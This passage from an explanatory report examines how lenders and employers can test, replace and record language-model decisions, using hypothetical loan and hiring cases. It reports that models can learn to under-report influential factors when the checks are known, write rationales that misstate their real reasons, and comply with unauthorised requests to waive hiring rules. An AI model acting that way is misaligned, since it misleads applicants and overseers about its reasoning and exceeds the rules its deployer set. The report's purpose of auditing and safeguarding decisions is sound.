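Lakemont should choose some of its tests without looking at the rationale. Otherwise, a vendor that trains its model to do well on those tests may teach it to cite fewer factors. Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation in which factors that a model reported as important were checked more often, and the model lost points whenever its report differed from a noisy test result. With these rules known in advance, the best strategy was to report 36.9% of the factors as having no influence, whatever their real effect. When they reserved 10% of the checks for factors chosen independently of the report, about 98% of the model's reports became truthful. Real language models followed these incentives closely when the prompt listed the payoffs, but much less when they had to work out the payoffs themselves, so the result is mainly a warning about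 future training.

Old test results may also stop applying. Roy and colleagues point out that a change to the model, prompt, output format or screening rules can alter how a system behaves. A test from March is weak evidence about a refusal in June if Lakemont rewrote its prompt in May.

### Why a tested reason is still post hoc

Lakemont ran its tests after the model had refused Victor. The results show how the model tends to treat his file, but not which calculation produced that particular refusal or what, if anything, the model inferred from the minority percentage. Any reason Lakemont now writes is therefore post hoc, even if the tests support it.

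The test result is still better evidence than the model's rationale, because the test could have shown that the reason was wrong. The model might have cited the debt ratio for any refused applicant whose ratio was 44%, whether or not it affected the decision. But if the ratio had been the main reason for refusing Victor, lowering it to an acceptable level should have sharply reduced the refusal rate, unless another factor was also enough for a refusal. Victor's own expert could run the same files through the same model and check for similar counts.

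## Deciding by explicit rules and using the model to read or write

Lakemont had to run Victor's file repeatedly because nobody had written down how its model decides. The lender could avoid much of this testing by deciding with its own written rules and using the model only to read documents or draft letters.

### Victor's application under a written rule

The design has four steps:

1. The model reads the application and supporting documents and fills in a fixed list of facts, noting where it found each one.
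2. Ordinary software applies Lakemont's rules to those facts.
3. The software records which rules the application passed and failed. This record is the rule's *trace*.
4. The notice takes its reasons from the trace.

Suppose Victor earns $7,500 a month and wants to borrow $310,000 against a house worth $350,000. His monthly debt payments, including the new mortgage, would be $3,300.

| Lakemont's rule | Victor | Result |
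|---|---|---|
| Debt-to-income ratio of at most 43% | 3,300 / 7,500 = 44% | Fails |
| Loan-to-value ratio of at most 90% | 310,000 / 350,000 = 89% | Passes |
| At least two years in current job | Three years | Passes |

Lakemont still refuses Victor, and the notice still cites his debt-to-income ratio, but the reason is now true. The software would approve him if his ratio were 38%. It would refuse the same application from another part of the city, because it never receives the neighbourhood figures. Victor can also act on the reason. If he cuts his monthly payments by $75, his ratio falls to 43% and he passes. Similarly, a rule requiring recent PayLine experience would still reject Joan, but a PayLine course would now get her an interview.

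Lakemont could use a simple scorecard instead of pass-or-fail rules. The model would answer a fixed set of questions, called a *rubric*, and software would weight the answers and add them up. Lakemont could then work out its reasons from the points lost on each question.

### Accuracy compared with direct judgement

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, tested a scorecard of this kind on the credit files of people with home equity loans. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote ten yes-or-no questions and revised them after seeing which files the scorecard had misjudged. The scorecard combined the answers by logistic regression:

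log( p / (1 − p) ) = b + w₁f₁ + … + w₁₀f₁₀

Here p is the estimated chance that the borrower is at risk of default, and each f is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The weights w and the constant b come from past files. The scorecard was right 69.0% of the time. When the same model judged the files directly, it was right 50.7% of the time, about as often as a coin toss. It labelled most borrowers as at risk and recognised at most 26% of the safe ones.

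The comparison favours the scorecard because it was trained on labelled files, while the direct judge was given none. A conventional method trained on word counts from the same files scored 62.3%, so much of the scorecard's advantage probably comes from the training data.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs in medicine, using the same guideline and the same small models. On one benchmark, the conclusion was right in 96.3% of cases when Qwen3-8B extracted the patient's facts and software applied the guideline, and in 83.2% when the model applied the guideline itself. Having several models discuss the case did not help. On a second benchmark, where the guideline often left several options open, the two designs differed by less than a percentage point.

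Explicit rules improve accuracy less when the model is stronger. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) describes a system in which language models write the rules and software applies them. The system beat each of three leading models on 949 legal test cases, but on 20 difficult insurance claims neither it nor GPT-5.4 made any mistakes. The company behind the study sells the system, so independent tests would be useful. For a lender, the study's most useful finding may be that GPT-5.4's score on a larger set of insurance claims rose from 96.6% to 100% in about a month, with no change in the model's name. Another silent update could lower the score, whereas a written rule changes only when somebody edits it.

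### What explicit rules leave out

A written rule covers only the facts its writers thought of. Victor's file might contain a letter from his employer confirming a pay rise next month. An underwriter or a language model could take that into account, but none of Lakemont's three rules covers it. Direct judgement can also be more accurate. When Butler and colleagues had the model sort news stories by topic, it was right 89.7% of the time on its own and 81.3% with the scorecard.

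*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) suggests using rules when the facts are known and models when the facts are buried in business descriptions or an underwriter's notes. A model can also identify recurring facts, which experts can turn into new rules. Lakemont could add "confirmed pay rise" to its list of facts and recalculate the ratio with the higher income.

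A scorecard may lose little accuracy by being simple. *Rule Forest* (2025), which had a model write yes-or-no questions for predicting rare outcomes such as a start-up's success, found that counting the yes answers was about as accurate as learning a weight for each question. It also warns that such questions may act as proxies for protected traits. Explicit rules can discriminate too, but Lakemont would have to write the neighbourhood into its rule to use it, and an examiner could read it there.

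Some of the information that a rule leaves out should be left out, as Victor's case shows. Since credit law requires lenders to give their actual reasons, it seems reasonable for them to give up a few points of accuracy. An employer without that duty could reasonably choose differently if it has evidence that its model's judgement predicts who will do the job well.

### How a hidden influence can return

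A trace accurately shows how the rule was applied, but the result depends on what the model read. Suppose $400 of Victor's $3,300 is a car loan that he has already paid off. His true ratio is 2,900 / 7,500 = 39%, and Lakemont has refused him because of a misreading. The trace correctly shows that he failed the debt rule, but the figure it gives is wrong.

*LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a similar error in a prototype at Erste Bank in Austria. Claude Opus 4.8 extracted 36 rules from the bank's lending policy and checked 11 real company loan applications against each rule. It found 11 of 13 known exceptions to the policy, and others that staff had overlooked. It missed one because the file listed conditions from an earlier loan, and the model could not tell whether they applied to the new loan. It missed the other because the application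 already mentioned the exception, so the model marked the rule as satisfied. Software applying the rules would not have made the second mistake, but in the prototype the model both extracted the rules and applied them.

The model's reading can be the weakest part of the design. Lu and colleagues had small models extract facts from lung cancer patients' records, then had software calculate the cancer's stage from those facts. The stage was exactly right in only 18% to 32% of cases.

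However, a misread fact is easier to catch than an unfaithful rationale. Victor knows what he owes, so he can object if his notice gives the figure of $3,300. A notice that says only "debt-to-income ratio" would not reveal the mistake.

Ratings leave more room for hidden influences than facts do. Suppose Carrow asks its model to rate Joan's payroll experience from 1 to 5, and her employment gap lowers the rating from 5 to 3. The trace will show the 3 but not the gap's effect on it. A rubric still lets Carrow, rather than the model, decide how much each requirement counts. When Roy and colleagues asked models for an overall score, the models gave a job's required qualifications unequal weight in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model.

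Experiments have found influences of this kind. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) found that models scoring interview answers on a five-point rubric penalised cautious phrasing. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 student essays and found that scores for different qualities partly reflected one general impression, known as a *halo*. Asking for each score separately halved the effect. Updating to a newer model version shifted scores by as much as 133 points out of 1,000, which may make a fixed pass mark harder or easier to reach. Regrading the same 20 essays detected four of the five shifts.

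Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested whether a rubric removes a bias in *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*. They rewrote the introductions to real résumés to express different attitudes to AI, then had GPT-4o compare two versions of the same résumé, either by making one overall choice or by scoring skills, impact and professionalism separately. The figures show how often it preferred the first version minus how often it preferred the second, in percentage points.

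| Versions compared | One overall choice | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI, or does not mention it | 81 | 14 |
| Uses AI pragmatically, or stresses checking it | 79 | 78 |
| Does not mention AI, or stresses checking it | 13 | 63 |

Separate scores greatly reduced the preference for people who trust AI, but they didn't help cautious candidates in one comparison and hurt them in another. A rubric is safer when its items are facts that someone can check, such as "nine years of payroll work" or "last used PayLine four years ago", because the gap has little room to affect them. If Carrow needs ratings, it can test them the same way it would test decisions, by rerunning edited files.

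Staff can also reintroduce a hidden influence by overriding the rule. Suppose Lakemont's loan officers waive the debt ceiling for 60 of every 100 applicants with a 44% ratio. The ceiling explains why Victor needed a waiver, but not why he didn't get one. If officers grant most waivers in the other part of the city, his neighbourhood has affected the decision again, and the trace will not show it. Lakemont should therefore compare waiver rates between neighbourhoods and record a reason for each waiver. Erste Bank's policy, for example, defines 16 exceptions that staff must document.

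Employees should not request waivers through the model. When the prompt contained only the hiring rule, the models that Roy and colleagues tested complied with 65% of unauthorised requests to drop a requirement and shortlist the candidate. Software can instead check an employee's permissions before applying a waiver. Waivers also may not improve decisions. Roy and colleagues cite research that links managers' overriding of test-based hiring recommendations with shorter job tenure among the people hired.

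### A true reason that leaves the applicant refused

After software makes the decision, a deployer might have a language model write the notice. Arunkumar V studied explanations of this kind. One true but useless explanation told the public-housing applicants about their assets but not their home.

The study calls the missing property *recourse validity*. Let D be the decision rule, x the applicant's file and C the facts that the explanation cites. Let G be the facts that define what the applicant is asking for. The cited facts that the applicant may change are then Δ = C \ G, meaning everything in C that is not in G. The explanation is recourse-valid if

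there is a file y that matches x on every fact outside Δ, with D(y) = allow.

An explanation is recourse-valid if changing only the facts it cites could reverse the refusal without altering the request. If Victor requests $310,000, an explanation that could help him only if he borrowed less is not recourse-valid.

There is an equivalent test that uses the reasons for the refusal. Each reason R₁, …, Rₖ is a smallest set of facts that, with the request unchanged, is enough for refusal. Provided that the request alone does not rule out approval, the explanation is recourse-valid exactly when

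Δ ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i from 1 to k.

The cited facts must include at least one from each reason. The housing family has R₁ = {assets} and R₂ = {home}, so an explanation that cites only the assets misses R₂, and one that cites both passes. Citing one reason can be enough if the reasons share a fact. Suppose one rule requires insurance on loans above 90% of a property's value, and another bars self-employed people from such loans. A self-employed applicant without insurance fails both rules, but a deposit large enough to bring the loan down to 90% would satisfy both.

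Three of the study's seven rule sets govern food assistance, public housing and student aid, and the other four govern access to computer systems. Software could examine every possible file under these rules and calculate the reasons exactly. In six of the seven rule sets, when a refusal had several reasons, citing just one almost never gave a way to reverse it. The 20 models wrote 141,750 explanations. Another model listed the facts that each explanation cited, and software checked whether changing them could reverse the refusal.

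The share of recourse-valid explanations fell as the number of reasons rose:

| Reasons for the refusal | 11 small open models | The same models, asked for every rule | Four open models with reasoning on | Five commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 59% | 90% | 97% | 99% |
| 3 | 33% | 71% | 92% | 98% |
| 4 or more | 12% | 43% | 76% | 84% |

On the test cases with several possible reasons, turning on reasoning raised four open models' scores from between 40% and 77% to between 89% and 99%. Longer reasoning helped some commercial models more than others. On cases with four or more reasons, it raised Claude Sonnet 5.5 from 76% to 93%, but Claude Haiku 4.5 only from 76% to 78%.

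Checking that an explanation cites a true reason did not identify useless explanations when a refusal had several reasons. For refusals with one reason, the check ranked a useful explanation from a small open model above a useless one 93% of the time, counting ties as half. For refusals with several reasons, it did so 49% of the time across all 20 models, where guessing would give 50%. An explanation that mentions only the family's assets and one that also mentions the home both cite a true reason, so the check cannot distinguish them. Scoring explanations by the share of the reasons they covered worked better, at 73%.

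Asking for every rule was the most effective simple instruction. Telling the model to say what the applicant should change made almost no difference. Asking it to address the applicant, at any length, helped nine of the 11 small models, mainly because they wrote more. Three of the small open models did best when given the full list of reasons that software had calculated, which raised their average to 95%.

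Recourse validity is also a generous standard, because it counts any successful change to the cited facts, even one not suggested in the explanation. When people made exactly the changes suggested by the same three models, the refusal was reversed only 17% to 21% of the time. Some applicants have no recourse because the refusal depends on facts they cannot change, such as citizenship. This was true of between 45% and 86% of the possible refusals with several reasons under the three sets of benefit rules. The agency should tell these applicants so in the letter instead of suggesting something to fix.

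### Writing the notice from the trace

Lakemont could have software fill in a template for Victor: "Your monthly debt payments of $3,300 would be 44% of your monthly income of $7,500. Our limit is 43%." The same trace always produces the same text, and Lakemont's lawyers need to approve each sentence only once. But someone has to write a sentence for every rule, and a notice for an applicant who fails six rules will read like a list.

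A model can write a more natural letter, explain unfamiliar terms and answer questions, but it can also leave out a failed rule or add a reason that the trace does not contain. Lakemont would need to compare the facts in the letter with the trace, then apply any change the letter suggests and run the rule again. Rerunning the rule takes little computation because software makes the decision. The hardest part is extracting the facts from the letter, which may require a second model. Arunkumar V compared the extracting model with a human reader on 200 explanations, and both led to the same verdict on 95%.

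A second model's general opinion of the letter is a weaker check. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply written rules and justify their decisions. About 40% of the correct decisions had incomplete justifications, under a strict standard that requires a justification to state every relevant condition. The best of 18 existing evaluators ranked a complete justification above an incomplete one only 57% of the time. Formal checks are more promising where the law is precise. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) translates welfare rules into logic so that software can test whether an explanation of a benefits decision complies with them.

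The template is the better choice for a credit notice because the notice is short, the trace already contains the reasons, and a model could only introduce errors. A model is more useful for a longer letter or a conversation with the applicant. Lakemont could then attach the template's list of reasons in case the model leaves one out.

Lenders usually give four reasons, and neither method settles what to do when an applicant fails more than four rules. Arunkumar V recommends naming every reason or at least saying that more than one applies. Lakemont could list the principal reasons in the notice, state that the application failed other rules too, and offer the full list, so that the applicant does not fix four problems and reapply without knowing about the rest.

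## What to keep in the decision record

Victor may challenge the refusal years after Lakemont sends the notice, when the loan officer has left and the vendor has replaced the model. Lakemont will then have only what it stored, so someone who wasn't there should be able to work out from the record what the model received and wrote, what the staff did with its output, and where the stated reason came from.

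Roy and colleagues want hiring records to separate evidence, assessments, exceptions and decisions, but they note that researchers have not yet tested whether such records help reviewers catch errors.

### Ten fields and the questions they answer

| Field | Later question it answers |
|---|---|
| The file as the model saw it, with the source of each fact | Did the model have this fact, and was it correct? |
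| The prompt | What did the deployer ask for, and which reasons could the model choose from? |
| Model and version | Can anyone still rerun the decision? |
| Settings | Would a rerun take place under the same conditions? |
| Raw output | What did the model recommend before anyone edited it? |
| Rationale, labelled as model text | Where did the wording in the notice come from? |
| Rule or criteria applied | What was the standard, and did the deployer apply it to everyone? |
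| Reviewer's own reasons, with the time of writing | Did the reviewer form a view before seeing the model's output? |
| Tests run | What evidence supports the stated reason? |
| Notice sent | What did the applicant learn, and does it match the other fields? |

The first field should hold both the applicant's original document and the text the model received, because software that converts a résumé to text may lose part of it. If the model compares candidates, the record should also include the other candidates' files and the order the model saw them in. When Roy and colleagues had four models choose between two résumés, all four picked the stronger one more often when it came second. Two of them picked it less than half the time when it came first.

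A score means little without the name of the model that produced it. For each model, Roy and colleagues found the score out of 100 that best separated its "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers. This was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. Joan's score of 58 would fall on the shortlist side for MiniMax-M3 and Nemotron-3-Ultra, but on the reject side for the other two.

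The label on the rationale matters because readers lose track of who wrote a sentence once people start copying it. A one-line label, "Written by the model after its recommendation, not tested", stops later readers from mistaking the rationale for a finding by Lakemont's staff. The software should also record the time of each human note automatically, because a recruiter who writes up her reasons on Friday may not remember whether she had seen the score on Tuesday.

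### Victor's record

Suppose that Victor completes his application on January 4, 2027, for a house in Colorado, and that Lakemont tests the model's reasons before it sends a notice. Its record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| File as the model saw it | Income $7,500 a month. Loan $310,000. Debt-to-income ratio 44%. Loan-to-value ratio 89%. Purpose: purchase. Type: conventional. Area income: 82% of the metropolitan level. Minority residents: 71%. The first six items come from the application and the last two from census data. The file contained no credit history. |
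| Prompt | Mortgage prompt 7, full text attached. It lists nine grounds for denial and asks for the decision first. |
| Model and version | Dated identifier returned with the reply, and the platform Lakemont used to reach the model. |
| Settings | Vendor's defaults. The vendor offers no control over randomness and reports no hidden reasoning for this reply. |
| Raw output | January 6, 10:02. "Deny. 1, 3." |
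| Rationale (model text) | 1, debt-to-income ratio; 3, credit history. The model wrote this after its decision. See tests. |
| Rule applied | Lending policy: debt-to-income ratio of at most 43%. In 2026, officers refused all 31 applications above 43%, including six that the model had recommended approving. |
| Reviewers' reasons | First officer, January 6, 10:14, after seeing the output: "Agree." Second underwriter, January 13, 09:30, without the model's output, the first officer's note or the area figures: "Debts $3,300, income $7,500, both verified. Ratio 44%, over the limit. No grounds for an exception. Refuse." |
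| Tests run | January 8, 50 runs of each version. Refusals: original 46; ratio lowered to 38%, 45; minority percentage changed, 27; both area figures changed, 3. Lakemont set the recommendation aside, removed the area figures from the prompt on January 11, and began a review of 240 earlier refusals. |
| Notice sent | January 14, full text attached. "Your monthly debt payments of $3,300 would be 44% of your monthly income of $7,500. Our limit is 43%. An AI system first assessed your application. We set its recommendation aside, and an underwriter made the decision." |

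The tests showed that Lakemont could not lawfully rely on the model's refusal, so a person decided the application again without the model. The debt ratio is the reason for that second decision, although it had no measurable effect on the model's recommendation. The record includes the 31 other applications to show that officers apply the ceiling to everyone.

Compare a file that holds only a paragraph from the model:

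> The applicant's debt-to-income ratio of 44% exceeds our 43% limit, and his credit history does not support a loan of this size. We have therefore declined the application under our lending policy.

This is easier to read than the table, and it is right about the ratio. But a reader cannot tell from it that a model wrote it, that the model never saw a credit history, or that the prompt included the neighbourhood's minority percentage. It omits the prompt and the model's version, so nobody could use it to rerun the application. It also omits what the loan officer thought, so Lakemont could not show that to Victor's lawyer if asked.

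### Why a rerun may not reproduce the decision

Some vendors let customers reduce the variation between identical runs by lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely word. Roy and colleagues set it to zero and still ran each résumé 20 times because the answers varied between calls. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page, the company removed temperature and other settings in the October 2026 version of its programming interface. A request that includes temperature now gets an error.

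Another setting, the *seed*, starts the model's random choices from the same number each time. Microsoft's *reproducible output* guide warns that responses may still vary even when the seed and the identifier for the system's configuration are the same. A user in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI's newer interface has no seed setting and that the company is phasing it out of the older one.

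This is why Lakemont needs the original output. Lakemont should also report its test results as rates and avoid promising a court that it can reproduce the January 6 answer.

A lender may eventually be unable to run the model at all. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 30, 2026, and withdrew the model on November 30, about 14 months after the date in the model's identifier. A lender that used this model to refuse a consumer loan on October 1 must keep the file until November 2028, but it could rerun the application for only two months.

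OpenAI likewise stops accepting requests to a model through its standard interface after the shutdown date. *Clarification needed*, another forum thread, quotes a schedule in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 shuts down on December 11, 2026. A developer there asks which version a related model's undated name will point to afterwards. That uncertainty is a good reason to record the dated name wherever the vendor provides one. The record should also include the platform, since Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate.

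A deployer should run its tests while the model is available, because it can't count on having access after the model is retired. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but it only hopes to make them available again. When a retirement is announced, the deployer should test any refusal an applicant has contested before the model is withdrawn. A deployer that runs a downloadable model on its own computers can avoid the problem by keeping a copy.

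### Reasoning that the vendor withholds

A deployer often cannot store the model's chain of thought because the vendor does not provide it. According to *Thinking*, an Anthropic page for customers, no setting returns the raw text, but customers can get a summary written by a different model. Claude 5 and later models return no reasoning text by default, so a deployer that wants the summary has to request it when sending the application to the model. On several models, a prompt that tries to get the model to include its internal reasoning in the visible reply may get a refusal.

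OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary only on request. It does report how many reasoning tokens the model produced, which is worth storing because it shows whether there was any hidden reasoning. If the vendor had reported 800 reasoning tokens for Victor's reply, the model might have considered the debt ratio before it wrote "deny", and Lakemont could not safely label the two reasons as written after the decision.

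Lakemont should store a summary if it gets one, but label it as one model's account of another model's text. The original chain of thought may omit factors that influenced the model's output, and a summary can omit more. Both companies can also return an encrypted copy of the reasoning, which lets the model continue from it in a later request. Lakemont could store this copy but not read it.

### What the logging standards cover

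ISO/IEC (2025) is a draft international standard for AI logs, which can include inputs, outputs, decisions, and events such as a person overriding the system. Companies would choose what to log according to risk, and would have to explain and justify that choice in their technical documentation. According to the draft, developers often can't know what is worth logging until a system is in use.

A companion European standard, prEN 18229-1, is meant to help providers show that they meet the AI Act's logging duty. Smith (2026) reported in June, in *Two standards, one architecture*, that neither standard was finished. The international one had reached its final draft, and the European one had gone out for comment.

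These drafts will help with versions, times and overrides, but only a little with reasons. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, lists the information that the international draft requires in a log. The list includes error codes, failed operations, recovery steps, timestamps, and the identities of components and users, but not why a system reached a decision.

The ISO/IEC draft requires logs to represent events accurately. Lakemont's log would meet this requirement if it stored "1, 3" exactly as the model wrote it, even though both reasons are wrong. The draft also mentions annotations, which are notes that a person or program adds to describe or interpret the system's behaviour. A vendor could file a rationale as an output, which is just text the model produced, or as an annotation, which would make it look like an established account of how the system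 behaved. Carrow should ask its vendor which it uses.

### How long to keep the record

| Law | Minimum period | What it covers | Does it require a reason for one decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | None for individual decisions | Published audit summary and notices to candidates | No |
| Federal hiring rules | One year from the record or the decision, whichever is later; until the case ends if a candidate files a charge | Any hiring record the employer makes | No, but they cover any reason it writes down |
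| Federal credit rules | 25 months from the notice for consumer loans, usually 12 for business loans | Application, information used to evaluate it, notice, reasons, written complaints | Yes, in the notice or on request |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Three years from the decision | Records needed to show compliance, such as version identifiers, changelogs and changes made to reduce risk | It requires a description of the tool's role; the draft rules would add principal reasons |
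| California employment rules | Four years | Data used in the system, produced by it, or used to customise it | No |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 for hiring and credit | Six months | Automatic logs | Not in the logs; Article 86 gives a separate right to an explanation |
| GDPR | None; the organisation may keep personal data only as long as it needs them | Personal data | Yes, on request, for automated decisions |

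When several US laws apply to the same file, the company must keep it until the last retention period ends. Carrow could simply keep all its American hiring records for four years. Federal rules require Lakemont to keep Victor's record until February 14, 2029, 25 months after the notice. Colorado's act requires Lakemont to keep it until January 13, 2030, three years after the decision. Victor has five years to sue under federal credit law, so Lakemont would be wise to keep the record until 2032.

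Carrow cannot just extend its four-year policy to Rotterdam. The GDPR requires it to have a reason for keeping a rejected candidate's data that long, and a California rule is not a good reason to keep the file of someone who applied in the Netherlands. Carrow would have to set a separate period based on how long a candidate there can bring a claim.

### Where one record can serve several duties

The ten fields in Victor's record would supply most of what Lakemont needs to write a federal credit notice, answer a request for more information under Colorado's act, or inform a reviewer who reconsiders the decision. If Victor had applied to the Irish company, the same fields would help that company answer a GDPR request. Lakemont would extract what each law requires and would rarely need to send the whole record.

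Some duties need separate records. A New York bias audit compares candidates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and Carrow should store those details where its recruiters and model cannot access them. The AI Act requires the system to generate logs while it runs, so Carrow could not compile them later from recruiters' notes. The software must also let Carrow hide fields from some users, for example to keep the score from a second reader.

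The vendor will also hold part of the evidence. Under the act passed by the Colorado General Assembly, developers must tell deployers about updates likely to have a material effect on a tool's output, and must keep their own version identifiers and changelogs for three years. Carrow's record can show which version scored Joan, but the vendor's changelog may be the only record of how that version differed from the next.

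### Objections to keeping this much

Privacy law gives deployers a reason to store less. The GDPR limits organisations to the personal data they need, and the ISO/IEC draft allows a company to restrict its logs for the same reason. This is also a good reason to put less into the prompt. Lakemont would have less to store and no unlawful influence to explain if it had never given its model the minority percentage.

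Privacy is a weaker argument for deleting what the model has already received. If Carrow erased Joan's prompt after a week and she then asked how it had used her data, it could not answer accurately. Carrow can instead protect her privacy by limiting who may open the file and deleting it on a fixed date. For the tests, it can record each edit to her résumé ("gap removed") instead of storing dozens of copies.

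Trade secrets are mostly a reason to be careful about disclosing a record, and Lakemont can store its prompt without showing it to anyone. Colorado's act does not require a deployer to reveal trade secrets, but a deployer that withholds information on this ground must tell the applicant, and a developer that does so must tell the deployer. The greater danger is that a vendor keeps the prompt and the version history to itself. In that case, if Joan sued, Carrow would have to defend the decision without evidence of how its tool made it.

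The ISO/IEC draft warns that logging adds cost and complexity and can slow a system down. Storing text costs very little. At 10 kilobytes each, Lakemont's 300,000 test runs a year would take up 3 gigabytes. Staff time costs more. If staff took two minutes to write down a reason for each of Lakemont's 2,000 refusals, they would spend about 67 hours a year on it. Lakemont could save those hours by not recording staff reasons, but the model's two numbers would then be the only reasons in most of its files.

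Lawyers may worry most that a detailed record will become evidence in court. Victor's record would help his lawyer, because it contains a test that points to the minority percentage and mentions 240 earlier refusals that may have the same fault. A company that runs such a test and then does nothing may well be worse off than one that never ran it.

But leaving the test out of the record would not remove much of the risk. Lakemont probably has to keep Victor's prompt anyway, and his expert could run the same test while the model is still available. Without its own record of the test, Lakemont could not show that it found the problem within days, stopped using the figure and had a person decide the application again.

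Lakemont could ask its lawyers to direct the testing, as Workday did, and argue that the results are confidential legal advice. This may suit a broad study of the whole system, but not the test behind Victor's notice, because Lakemont would generally have to give up that protection to use the results in its own defence. Lakemont should settle these questions before anyone complains, since a court may assume that records deleted after a complaint would have hurt the lender's case.
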